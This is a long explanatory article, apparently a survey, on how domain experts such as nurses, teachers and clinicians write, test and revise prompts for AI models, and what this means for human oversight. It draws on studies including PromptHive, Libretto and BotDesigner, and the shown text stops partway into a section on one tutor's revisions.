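# Prompt development by domain experts: how specialists write, test and revise instructions for AI models, and what this changes about oversight

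## What it means for a domain expert to develop a prompt

Prompt development by domain experts means that people who know a subject, such as nurses, teachers or lawyers, write the instructions for an AI model's work in that subject. They don't need to know how to program. They write in ordinary language, run the text on a model, read the result and change the wording until the output suits them. The finished instructions may serve only the person who wrote them, or they may govern a tutoring chatbot that a whole school uses. The practice spread after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, since anyone who can type a sentence can use a chat window. It also lets specialists directly decide part of how software behaves, which programmers used to decide, sometimes on a specialist's advice.

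### Models, prompts and what lasts between conversations

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that its developers set by training.

A prompt is the text that someone gives a model to direct its output. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) credits Brown and colleagues with establishing that large models can do new tasks from instructions and examples in their input, with no change to the weights. An expert's instructions therefore affect the model only while they are part of its input.

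A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that software places before every conversation, usually hidden from the end user. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how one is assembled in a tool that lets middle school teachers build chatbots. Teachers fill in two text boxes, Purpose and Rules, in their own words, and can also set sliders for traits such as formality. Each slider position stands for a sentence that an administrator wrote in advance. When a student asks something, the software joins these pieces into one block, adds the earlier conversation and the new question after it, and sends the model the whole text.

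A rule in that block only shifts the probabilities of the model's responses. Riahi and colleagues point out that configured instructions do not guarantee consistent behaviour, because chatbots drift during long conversations and some give students the answers that a teacher's rules told them to hold back.

The same prompt can also give different outputs on different runs. Most of this variation arises because software usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a 60% chance is passed over four times in ten. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but the output often still varies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from an AI company, traces this remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. A server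 processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Other people's requests can therefore alter a probability slightly, which can change the choice between two nearly equal tokens and, with it, the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports significant differences in responses after changes to batch size or to the number and version of the processors. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer, because a tiny early difference can lead to another line of reasoning. One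 good output is therefore weak evidence that a prompt's next output will be good, even with the same input.

By default, a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Anything that seems to carry over, such as a system prompt, is text that other software has stored and added to the input again. The same is true of several features that *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) lists as common by late 2025: projects that preserve context across sessions, memory that holds facts about the user, and "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions. In Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing coding and other work to an AI agent, a skill is a folder with a required instruction file and optional scripts and reference material (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, 2026). Users can share these folders with each other.

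A badly worded line in a stored system prompt affects every conversation until someone edits it, whereas a badly worded request in an ordinary chat affects only that chat. The model can also change while the stored text stays the same. The teachers in the study by Riahi and colleagues, for example, could switch among six models at any moment without editing their rules. Vishnyakova stresses that authors always design a prompt for a specific model and task, and that wording that works well on a large cloud model may produce unpredictable results on a small one.

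### Write, run, read, revise

An invented case shows the basic cycle. A nurse on an orthopaedic ward wants help writing discharge instructions, which tell patients how to look after themselves at home. The nurse writes the prompt "Using the notes below, write discharge instructions in plain language", pastes in the notes of a made-up patient who has had a hip replacement, and runs it.

The draft is clear, friendly and well organised, but it suggests ibuprofen for pain, and the notes show that the patient is taking a blood thinner. The nurse knows that the two together raise the risk of bleeding, and adds the line "Mention only medicines on the discharge medication list." The next draft leaves out ibuprofen, but the nurse notices that it has no guidance on when to phone the ward, and adds another line. After five or six rounds, the draft is as good as one the nurse would have written, and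 the nurse saves the prompt.

This cycle is one of the best ways to find out what one wants from a model, and much of its value comes from reading the output. The nurse thought of the rule about medication lists only after seeing the ibuprofen, and each round took under a minute.

It is much weaker as proof that the prompt works. The nurse has seen good output for one patient, on one model, on one day. The next patient's notes may have no medication list, and the new rule could then produce a sheet that leaves out pain relief. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* describes this as "manual overfitting". In machine learning, a system overfits when it does well on the examples used to build it and badly on others. Here the prompt's author tunes the wording to a few visible inputs and holds none back for testing.

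### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

People who build or buy AI systems often promise a "human in the loop". The phrase covers two jobs. One is shaping the rules before use, as the nurse did by adding the line about medicines. The other is checking each output during use, as the nurse would if they read every sheet before a patient received it.

In an ordinary chat, the same person writes the prompt and checks the response. Vishnyakova describes the human there as a permanent participant who formulates the query, reads the response and adjusts. The two jobs separate once other people start to use the prompt. Suppose the hospital connects the nurse's prompt to its patient website, and patients get their sheets directly. The hospital can truthfully say that a clinician was in the loop, because a nurse shaped the rules. But only the patient reads the sheet, and patients are poorly placed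 to spot a dangerous line about ibuprofen.

Similar phrases in education also fail to distinguish the same two jobs. Riahi and colleagues discuss "teacher-in-the-loop" designs, in which teachers have the authority to configure, adjust or override a chatbot. A teacher can configure the chatbot the evening before class, but has to see a reply to override it, which is difficult with thirty students typing at once. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) separates the duties more clearly, telling companies to decide who reviews AI agents' performance and who has the authority to update the workflows the agents run. That review may still happen weeks after the outputs have reached people, so it is a weaker safeguard than checking each output.

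Checking sheets and writing rules can't replace each other. Correcting a bad sheet doesn't fix what caused it. A better rule may prevent many more bad sheets if the model follows it, but people can only write rules for problems that somebody has thought of or seen.

### Three working arrangements

How much of this work the expert does alone varies a great deal. At one end, the expert writes and publishes the prompt without needing an engineer, using a no-code platform, a website that handles everything except the wording. On Playlab, a nonprofit platform for educators, the author writes a system prompt in ordinary language and shares the resulting chatbot through a link. *EduWild* (2026) covers a training program in which 87 educators made 224 chatbots on Playlab. Some platforms add checks before release. *From Tools to Teacher-Built Teammates* (Kadir, 2026) presents a system in which a teacher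 describes a learning activity in plain English and gets a preview, the software runs safety checks, and the activity goes to review before other people can install it.

In other projects, experts work with developers. The expert supplies knowledge of the subject and judges the output, while the developers connect the model to data, control access and build the tests. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it would place 6,000 industry and engineering experts with its customers to build AI systems together, after trying this arrangement on more than 330 projects. One of these produced an agent that helps the drug company Novo Nordisk analyse clinical data under strict compliance requirements. Companies use earnings calls to promote their business, and Microsoft did not say on this one who wrote the agent's instructions or who could change them. Researchers have also built shared workspaces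 for such teams. One is CoPrompt, which *Botender* (2025) describes as a way for programmers to share prompts with collaborators and request prompts from them.

In a newer arrangement, the expert judges the model's replies and software revises the prompt. *PromptDecipher* (2026) presents a tool in which a teacher chats with a draft tutor and rewrites any bad reply as the tutor should have given it. Software then analyses the correction, proposes a change to the system prompt and tests the new version on prepared scenarios. The argument for this approach is that a good author has to be a learning designer, an interaction designer and a quality tester, and teachers rarely fill those roles in practice.

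One correction can fit many rules. If the nurse deletes the ibuprofen sentence, the software might add "never recommend ibuprofen", "name only listed medicines", or "check every medicine against the patient's other drugs". Each rule would fix this sheet, but they would lead to quite different sheets for the next patient, so somebody who knows nursing still has to read the rule the software wrote.

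### Why experts, and what they inherited

Teams bring in experts mainly for their ability to tell a correct output from one that only sounds correct. A model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. The ibuprofen sentence had no grammatical error or odd phrase to alert a reader, and a programmer without medical training would probably have accepted it.

Modest evidence from other fields supports this. In *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), participants in software engineering said that a well-structured prompt can still fail if it lacks the assumptions and conventions of its field. They said prompting skill combines knowledge of models, the subject and the organisation. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) tested AI tools that build spreadsheets from written descriptions. The tools sometimes did very well, but their results were often impossible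 to reproduce. The paper concludes that users must be able to evaluate individual cell formulas, which rules out novices. The experiments were simple and entry-level, with eight short problems in the main set. Still, the finding closely fits the nurse's case, because the people who most need the help are the least able to check it.

However, knowing a subject does not make someone good at writing prompts. Riahi and colleagues cite earlier work in which open-ended prompt writing led non-technical educators to make configuration errors or give up on the tool. They responded by breaking the task into labelled boxes.

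Researchers studied this problem well before chatbots, under the name end-user programming. End-user programmers are people who write programs because they need the result, not as a profession, such as accountants who write spreadsheet formulas. *Cocobo* (2024), a paper on letting non-programmers customise robots, lists the field's main methods as visual programming, programming in natural language, and programming by demonstration, in which the user shows the machine what to do. In prompt tools, sliders and labelled boxes resemble visual programming, system prompts are written in natural language, and the edited replies in PromptDecipher are demonstrations. Reynolds and McDonell described prompting as "programming in natural language" in 2021. *Requirements are All You Need* (2024) proposed that end users should conceive, test and deploy whole programs from a statement of requirements.

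Domain experts who write prompts face two old questions: how someone with no training in testing can find the faults in what they have made, and who will maintain it when they change jobs. The first remains hard to answer. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* that people without AI expertise design and test prompts opportunistically rather than systematically. Faults can also be harder to notice in a prompt than in a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet shows an error when someone misspells a function, and otherwise returns the same total every time, while a muddled prompt still produces a page of confident-sounding text, which may be different tomorrow. Some of the skill may be quick to teach, though. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) reports that a 45-minute lesson improved students' performance at getting an AI to write code, and their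 confidence in doing it.

Nobody has a good count of how many non-programmers now configure AI systems. The most direct figure comes from Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (June 2026), in which 13% of workers report building AI automations. Section sells AI training, so it has an interest in a low number. Usage data from Codex suggest fast growth. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. These figures include developers, who are still the largest group on Codex, and count the use of preinstalled skills. Running a skill is also much easier than writing one, so the share of users who write their own standing instructions is probably much lower.

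## Stating what the prompt must do, and the skill this takes

The nurse added each rule to the discharge prompt only after a draft had gone wrong. An alternative is to list beforehand what every good sheet must contain. Software engineers call each such condition a requirement. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* that people should focus on requirements and leave tricks of wording to software, because software can't supply a requirement that its user never stated.

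Experts find this hard because much of their knowledge is tacit, and they have never put it into words. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, give an example from a liver cancer researcher. Doctors use "performance status" to describe how well a patient is coping, but the notes often don't record it. The researcher teaches students to work it out from the most recent notes by looking for signs such as a walking aid or a nursing home address. This rule came up because the researcher was describing how to train a student, and asking for a definition of performance status would probably not have produced it. Explaining the job to an imagined trainee is therefore a good way to start a prompt.

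Complaints about a draft are another source of requirements, but the expert has to restate them as instructions for what the model should do. Ma and colleagues describe a user who dislikes that a chatbot didn't introduce itself. The requirement is that it should open by introducing itself and listing what it can help with. People often stop at the complaint, or write something too general for a model to apply, such as "delete harmful content" without defining "harmful". Reading drafts can also change what the expert wants, so the requirements remain open to revision.

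A model can help with the wording too. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared several sources of guidance on tutoring, including a three-step framework from interviews with expert tutors and guidance that a model wrote from a set of tutoring conversations. The title gives the conclusion. An expert who can't explain a habit could similarly collect a dozen pieces of past work, have a model propose the rules behind them, and strike out the wrong ones. That last step still takes an expert, since some of the patterns will be coincidences.

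### From a vague prompt to a specified one

The nurse's first prompt was "Using the notes below, write discharge instructions in plain language." The table shows the prompt rewritten for hip replacement patients, assuming a nurse checks each sheet before handing it over.

| Part | Line in the prompt | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "The sheet should get the patient safely through the first two weeks at home." | Without a time span, drafts mix tonight's care with advice for next year. |
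| Audience | "Most readers are over 70, tired and on strong painkillers. Explain every medical word." | "Plain language" depends on who is reading. |
| Source material | "Take current medicines only from the discharge medication list, never from the admission notes." | The admission notes include drugs that the ward has since stopped. |
| Steps | "Compare the two lists. Under 'For the nurse', name any medicine that is only on the admission list." | The patient may still have the old tablets at home, or the ward may have left one off the new list by mistake. |
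| Exceptions | "Include limits on bending the hip only if the surgeon's note orders them." | Surgeons differ on this, and patients need their own surgeon's advice. |
| Prohibitions | "Never tell the patient that a symptom is normal." | A reassuring line about a swollen calf could delay treatment for a blood clot. |
| Format | "One page, with the ward's number and the reasons to phone at the top." | A worried patient has to find these quickly. |
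| Missing information | "If there is no discharge medication list, leave out the medicines section and put MEDICATION LIST MISSING at the top." | The sheet would otherwise leave out pain relief with no warning to the nurse. |

Other projects have revised prompts in similar ways. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, rewrites the question "What are the treatment options for diabetes?" to name the 2023 guidelines that the answer should follow. In *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, researchers extracting facts from published studies found that ChatGPT often made incorrect inferences, so they repeatedly told it to rely strictly on what the text stated. Without such an instruction, a model tends to fill gaps with plausible information.

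The model can also be told to ask for missing information. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short, vague prompts with two improved versions on four everyday tasks, using ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Prompts rewritten from a checklist (role or rules, context, answer format) averaged 7.50 out of 8, compared with 5.67 for the vague prompts and 6.67 when the model first asked one to three questions, which took about twice as many turns. The size of the gain means little, because the researchers graded the outputs themselves and a prompt like "Plan a vacation in Europe" is easy to improve on. Questions also only work if someone is there to answer them, and a patient reading a sheet at home can't tell the model what the surgeon ordered.

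The table has no line such as "You are a world-class orthopaedic nurse", although many guides recommend one. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing Pretend* that expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy on hard academic questions, and they recommend task-specific instructions instead. A persona may still affect tone. Ghosh's checklist included a role, but the study didn't test the parts separately, so the context and format lines may account for the whole gain.

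### Which requirements need stating

Nobody can write down every requirement, but a model meets many unstated ones by default. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements each for explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half the requirements for its task, and they checked the outputs against all 20.

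In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Developers didn't seem to know which requirements they needed to state, since the models met 65.2% of those taken from existing prompts without being told to. The nurse probably doesn't need a line asking for clear headings, but the line about bending the hip is worth including.

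Stating every requirement also has a drawback, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average. When a prompt contained 19, the figure fell to 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 79.7% for Meta's smaller Llama 3.3. But if a requirement is left unstated, a model that meets it now may stop meeting it after an update. When the researchers moved their prompts to a newer version of the same model, large drops in compliance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the full list outside the prompt, checking outputs against all of it, and stating only the requirements that the current model misses.

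The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones can probably handle longer lists. They probably also do more by default, though o3-mini, the reasoning model in the study, reached only 44.7%. Even a better model won't have a particular surgeon's orders unless someone puts them in the prompt or the notes.

### Instructions and worked examples

An author can also show the model what to do by including a few sample inputs with the right output for each, which researchers call few-shot prompting. Beginners underuse it. They tend to write to a model as they would to a person, with instructions and no examples, according to earlier research cited in *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues, 2024).

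Instructions work better than examples for anything that should hold in every case, especially prohibitions and what to do about missing information. A colleague can read a rule and disagree with it, and the rule also covers inputs very different from those its author had in mind. Examples work better when the expert can recognise the right answer more easily than define it, as with tone or a borderline category. *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles on precision oncology* used a model to pick out cancer trials that met certain criteria. It refined the description of each criterion and added examples where the concept remained ambiguous.

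*A dataset for document level Chinese financial event extraction* describes both repairs in one project. The researchers had GPT-3.5 label events in financial documents and then reviewed its mistakes. Where it did badly on a type of event, they added correct examples of that type. Where it filled in details with words that weren't in the document, they proposed a rule that the text must be verbatim. An example of correct copying would have been a poor substitute for that rule, because it would not have stated that exact copying was required.

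Examples also carry details that the author never meant as instructions. If the nurse pastes in a good sheet written for one patient, its line about a raised toilet seat may turn up in the sheet of a patient who had wrist surgery. Using two or three varied examples reduces this risk, and so does noting what each one illustrates. Anyone who later changes a rule also has to update the examples, or the model will get contradictory instructions.

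### Clinicians specifying a task

The study by Sivaraman and colleagues is the most detailed account of experts trying to do all this. It examines clinical data abstraction, which means turning patient records into a table, for example with a column for cancer stage. Researchers have mostly done this by hand. Over eight months, the team designed a tool called Libretto with seven cancer research groups at two institutions, then watched them use it. The nine participants, seven physicians and two clinical data analysts, attempted 14 tasks on real records using GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

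A specification in Libretto had three parts: a prompt, a schema describing the fields to fill in, and examples with invented notes. The team expected this stage to be simple, since many participants had already started the task by hand and only had to write down the instructions they had followed. But only two of the 14 tasks passed this stage without significant trouble.

The three-part format was too involved for the physicians to fill in during a working session, so they asked for help, and the team added a button that generated a full specification from a short description. One physician asked for two tumour markers from pathology reports and got a usable prompt on the first try. Another physician's generated prompt produced more than 300 results for a single patient, most of them duplicates.

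Participants rarely made major edits to these drafts, even when a draft didn't match what they wanted. Some found the schema and examples confusing and left them alone. The generated text repeated the same instruction in all three parts. When one physician corrected the prompt, the schema and examples still had the old version, so the physician went back to using the button for every change. Participants often couldn't express the change they wanted until they had talked it over with the data team. The researchers then tried a simpler form, a list of variables to define. Participants liked the list as a guide but still wanted software to fill it in, and one said, "I like that it decides for me."

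The physicians needed the data team most for choosing which notes to give the model. The first batches contained many irrelevant notes, and the physicians didn't know how the hospital database sorted them, so picking the right set took hours of discussion. Libretto let them filter notes with SQL, a language for querying databases, but most of the physicians couldn't read the queries. The engineers struggled to express in SQL which notes a doctor trusts. One participant would take a date of diagnosis from a pathology specimen but never from a provider's note, because such notes are not always accurate. The data team also had to write code for steps that the specification couldn't handle, such as finding the highest cancer stage across several notes.

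The physicians were also poor at predicting which items would be difficult for the model. One expected cancer stage to be easy, but it was one of the hardest items because specialists describe it in different ways and it changes over time. Working out why a patient had missed a colonoscopy needed very little refinement, even though it takes more inference.

Some of these difficulties are specific to Libretto, since a nurse writing one plain system prompt would not have to keep a schema consistent with it. The study was also small, and nobody formally measured whether the final outputs were accurate. But the question of which notes to trust would come up with any tool, and only the clinicians knew the answer. They could explain it to an engineer in conversation much more easily than they could write it into a specification.

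### Which skill matters most

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs Reward Expertise*, argues that subject knowledge is the most important skill in prompting. The argument is based on a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Tao wrote short messages, pushed back when a step looked more complicated than it should, and almost never took the model's advice on where to go next. Goedecke points out that anyone can copy this style, but it takes a mathematician to notice which step looks odd.

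This is convincing about conversations, where the expert can correct each reply. It is weaker support for standing instructions, whose author has to foresee an odd step and won't be there to correct it. Goedecke also offers an illustration rather than an experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) cites earlier research in which subject experts with basic prompting skills got better results than AI-guided prompting without subject knowledge. Its own study of people using GPT found that knowledge wasn't enough and that users also had to question the outputs and keep refining their conclusions.

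Comparisons of people with more and less expertise have given mixed results. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) reviews research on programming with AI and finds that prior experience helped significantly in some studies and made no significant difference in others, while in some AI made experts perform worse. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) lists more cases in which experts fared badly with AI, including professionals whom it slowed down in open-source software work. These results don't refute Goedecke, because an expert who works more slowly with AI than without it may still get far more out of the model than a beginner would. Most of this research also concerns people doing their own work with AI, which is a different job from writing rules for other people's conversations.

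The evidence is better on whether people can learn to state requirements. Ma and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 30 people who were new to prompting, 15 in each group. In the tests, participants saw a finished application, such as a travel chatbot or a tic-tac-toe game, and had to write a prompt that would reproduce it. Their score was the average of the share of the application's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the share of the application's features that appeared when GPT-4o ran the prompt.

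Between the tests, one group spent 40 minutes practising listing requirements with a tutoring program that pointed out what was missing or wrong. The other group watched a 20-minute video on standard prompting techniques and practised with ChatGPT. The requirements group's score rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the other group's rose by 0.7 points. Half the score directly measured the skill the requirements group had practised, which favours that group, but its output scores also rose by 12.7 points.

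Participants scored low at the start even though they had the right answer in front of them, as a working application or sample conversations. They still left most of it out. Since they didn't have to decide what they wanted, their difficulty was in noticing that they had to say it. Prompts with more missing requirements produced clearly worse output, while the number of incorrect requirements made almost no difference. Training cut omissions from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, and incorrect requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7.

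The researchers repeated the analysis with o3-mini, a stronger model from early 2025, and the gap widened, with the first group gaining 23 points and the second 2. Well-stated requirements seem to be more valuable with better models, which are more likely to carry them out. Rewriting the second group's prompts with a popular prompt-improving tool raised that group's gain only to 7.3 points. The tool added some obvious features but never a custom one, such as crossing out the winning squares.

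The trial can't show whether subject knowledge or skill with requirements matters more, because the researchers chose tasks that needed no specialist knowledge. Even after training, the best participant scored 63%. People can sometimes improve without teaching. MIT Sloan describes an experiment in which nearly 1,900 people used different versions of the image generator DALL-E. Changes in how people prompted accounted for nearly half of the improvement that came with the better version. Pictures may be an easy case, since a missing object is much easier to notice than a missing drug warning.

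Bashardoust and colleagues tested training on people who did have professional knowledge. In April 2024, 29 science journalists in Switzerland used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn a research abstract into a social media post of up to 280 characters. They then took a two-hour course in prompting and wrote a post about a second abstract. Their rating of their own expertise rose from 3.38 to 3.72 out of 7, a statistically significant change after adjustment for age and other factors. Their rating of ChatGPT's helpfulness fell from 4.93 to 4.76, which could be chance, or could be because the course had taught them what to look for. In interviews, journalists complained about the style, which one compared to a "secondary school dissertation".

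The quality of the posts showed no clear effect. A panel of 285 ordinary readers noticed no significant difference on any of ten measures. An academic expert scored accuracy by subtracting a point for each error and adding one for each useful detail. Half the journalists wrote about psychiatric hospitalisation first and gun violence second, and the other half did the reverse:

| | Psychiatric hospitalisation | Gun violence |
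|---|---|---|
| Group that began with hospitalisation | −2.31 (before training) | −1.06 (after training) |
| Group that began with gun violence | −1.08 (after training) | −0.15 (before training) |

Bashardoust and colleagues compare the scores within each column, where accuracy seems to improve with training on one article and get worse on the other. They suggest that the effect depends on the article's difficulty. But across the rows, the group that began with gun violence scored higher on both articles. A simpler explanation may be that this group contained more careful writers and the course did almost nothing for accuracy. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the experiment had no untrained comparison group. Bashardoust and colleagues published the final version in May 2026, but the model they tested was already dated when the experiment took place.

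The journalists' course and the video in the trial by Ma and colleagues both covered general techniques, such as giving examples and asking the model to reason in steps, and both achieved very little. In the training that worked, people listed requirements and learned which ones they had missed, because the researchers had a complete list to check against. A nurse writing a new prompt has no such list. The nearest substitute is a colleague who knows the ward and will check the prompt for missing requirements.

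## Trying a prompt and revising it

Once the nurse has listed the requirements, somebody still has to run the prompt, work out why an output is wrong, change the wording and decide whether the change helped. Two studies recorded how people do this, one with beginners who built a chatbot in about an hour and the other with mathematics tutors who wrote prompts for a whole algebra textbook.

### Ten beginners and a cooking chatbot

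Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues asked ten people without expertise in AI to design a chatbot that would talk someone through cooking a recipe. The participants worked with a 2022 version of GPT-3 in BotDesigner, a tool the researchers made for the study. They wrote instructions in ordinary language, chatted with the bot to see how it behaved, and edited the instructions.

BotDesigner also supported systematic testing. An author could collect conversations in which the bot had gone wrong and try a revised prompt on all of them. This helps the author check whether a change fixes the fault in other conversations and whether it causes a new fault somewhere else, which they can't learn from a single chat.

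None of the ten used it. They chatted until the bot did something they disliked, changed the prompt and chatted again. They treated a fault as fixed after one good response, and after one bad response they tended to decide that the model couldn't do what they wanted and to give up on ideas that might have worked with different wording, or even with the same prompt run again.

Like many beginners, the participants also instructed the bot as they would a person, with explanations and no examples. They may have generalised from one conversation because they were treating the bot like a person there too. A kitchen assistant who salts the pasta water after one reminder can reasonably be expected to do it again tomorrow, but a model doesn't form a habit this way, and its one success may have been luck.

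These people were not domain experts, since cooking wasn't their profession. A chef would probably have noticed more faults in the bot's advice. Many of them could program but still didn't test their prompts, which makes the result more worrying. However, they had only an hour with an unfamiliar tool, and nobody was going to cook from the finished bot. The model was also far weaker than current ones, so some of their failures would not happen today. But the habit of judging a prompt by one conversation doesn't depend on the model, and better models may encourage it by producing a good first answer more often.

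### What goes wrong with "Don't say ..."

An author who dislikes a phrase in the output often adds a line that begins "Don't say". Suppose one of the nurse's drafts contains "Some swelling is normal", which could persuade a patient with a blood clot to stay at home. The nurse adds "Don't say that swelling is normal" and runs the prompt again.

A colleague would guess the reason for the rule and avoid any similar reassurance, but the model may write that swelling "is to be expected", which follows the rule's wording and is just as dangerous. On some runs it may still write "normal". If the nurse runs the prompt once and sees neither phrase, either could still reach a later patient. A better prompt would state what the sheet should contain: "Tell the patient to phone the ward at once about a swollen or painful calf."

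Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often a ban on a word fails. The experiment used 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer, such as the capital of France, and told a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer in one word without using the obvious one. For each prompt, Rana first computed P₀, the probability that the model would give the obvious word if there were no ban. The ban failed in 5% of outputs when P₀ was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. This curve describes the average failure rate:

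p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

The chance that a model will use a banned phrase rises with P₀, its probability of producing the phrase without the ban, from about 5% at P₀ = 0 to about 45% at P₀ = 1. Bans are least reliable for the phrases a model is most likely to produce, which are usually the ones an author wants to ban.

When banning a word failed, it was more often because the ban lowered the word's probability too little than because it raised it. Among prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban cut the probability by an average of 0.90 where it worked and 0.19 where it failed. A popular explanation for the failures is that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it, but this happened in only 27% of them (and in 13% of the successes).

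One-word answers are a hard test of a ban because they leave no room to rephrase. Bans did much better in a game of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using any of five related words on a card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play the game in Italian. With no ban, Google's small Gemma 3 model produced an acceptable description for 34.0% of the cards, and listing the forbidden words in the prompt raised this to 91.2%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% when it reasoned before answering, but only 72.2% when it didn't. A ban is therefore worth writing, especially for a reasoning model, but even a 97.4% success rate would leave 26 faulty outputs in every thousand.

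AI companies don't entirely follow their own advice about negative instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, recommends telling the model what to do instead of what not to do, but also suggests the line "Do not start with phrases like 'Here is...'". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers a starter prompt that forbids "delve" and "leverage". For tone and format, a positive instruction is usually enough. For anything dangerous, the nurse should write both kinds of instruction, stating what the patient's sheet must include about a swollen calf and what it must never include.

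### Ten tutors and an algebra textbook

In *PromptHive*, Reza, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied ten mathematics tutors who did know their subject and had written hints by hand for OATutor, an open-source program that gives students practice problems and step-by-step help. The tutors now had to write prompts to make a model produce the hints for a college algebra textbook with 59 lessons.

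The researchers built a tool, also called PromptHive, that let tutors compare prompts on the same screen where they wrote them. A tutor loaded the textbook's problems, pressed a dice button to pick some at random, and read the hints the prompt produced for them. Buttons marked A, B and C switched between versions of the prompt, each shown with its output. Tutors could save a good prompt to a shared library for others to copy and edit. Before starting, they also received a short guide that told them to write clear instructions and test changes systematically. The cooking participants had to think of these practices themselves.

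In a 90-minute session, each tutor wrote a prompt for the whole book and then prepared prompts for about six lessons. Each tutor ran prompts 30 times on average, a little over four times per finished prompt. The tutors tailored prompts for 51 of the 59 lessons and kept a whole-book prompt unchanged for the other eight. Reza and colleagues take this as evidence that the tutors wanted to apply their own judgement. It may be, but the session's instructions asked the tutors to test and refine prompts for those lessons, and nobody measured whether the tailored versions produced better hints.

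Sharing prompts seems to have helped. Several tutors said that other people's prompts gave them ideas, and the most influential prompt shaped the lesson prompts of four other tutors. That prompt had no upvotes, so a library that ranks prompts by votes could easily place its most useful one near the bottom.

The tutors found writing prompts in PromptHive much easier than writing hints by hand. On a standard questionnaire about mental workload, their average rating fell from 55.17 out of 100 for the manual method to 26.73 for PromptHive. However, they rated the manual method from memory of earlier work, and their PromptHive rating was based on a session in which they wrote prompts but left the corrections to other people.

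Reza and colleagues then tried the hints on students. They recruited 358 undergraduates online and analysed the 225 who completed every part of at least one lesson. In each lesson, students answered three questions, worked through five problems with either PromptHive hints or the older handwritten ones, and then answered the same three questions again. Scores rose by 8.13 percentage points with the PromptHive hints and 7.47 with the handwritten ones. The p-value was 0.688, so a difference at least this large would be common if the two kinds of hint were equally good.

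The paper concludes that PromptHive's hints were on a par with handwritten ones. The data are compatible with that but don't establish it, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide how big a difference would matter and then show that the true one is very probably smaller. Reza and colleagues didn't run such a test, and their results for single lessons, with 21 to 34 students in each group, vary widely. In one lesson, students gained 21.44 points with handwritten hints and 10.11 with PromptHive. In another, they gained 10.34 with handwritten hints and 21.50 with PromptHive. In a third, scores fell by about nine points with both.

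The study also had no group without hints, so part of both gains may come from answering the same questions twice. Students with PromptHive hints spent longer on average in eight of the ten lessons, so they may have learned less per minute.

The hints also needed a lot of work after the tutors had finished. Software generated 30 versions of the hints for each of 80 questions and picked the most typical one. Two of the researchers then spent 9 hours and 34 minutes, or about seven minutes per question, correcting the results, mostly so that they would display properly in OATutor. One tutor recalled that writing hints by hand took five to ten minutes per question, so the corrections may have used up most of the time saved on these questions.

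The paper estimates that PromptHive cut the total time to write hints by a factor of 30. But the corrections covered only ten lessons, and correcting all 59 at the same rate would take about 56 hours. The faults were mainly in formatting, so the method doesn't inherently require this extra time. As the paper suggests, the people who made the corrections could have written formatting rules into the tool's instructions from the start.

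The tutors were also an unusual group of experts. All of them were between 18 and 24, and seven of the ten had studied computing or data science. A teacher with 20 years of experience would probably know more about where students get stuck, but might not adapt to the tool as quickly.

### One tutor's revisions

PromptHive logged every run, and Reza and colleagues published the sequence for one tutor, who taught seventh-grade mathematics. This is how that tutor's prompt for the whole textbook developed:

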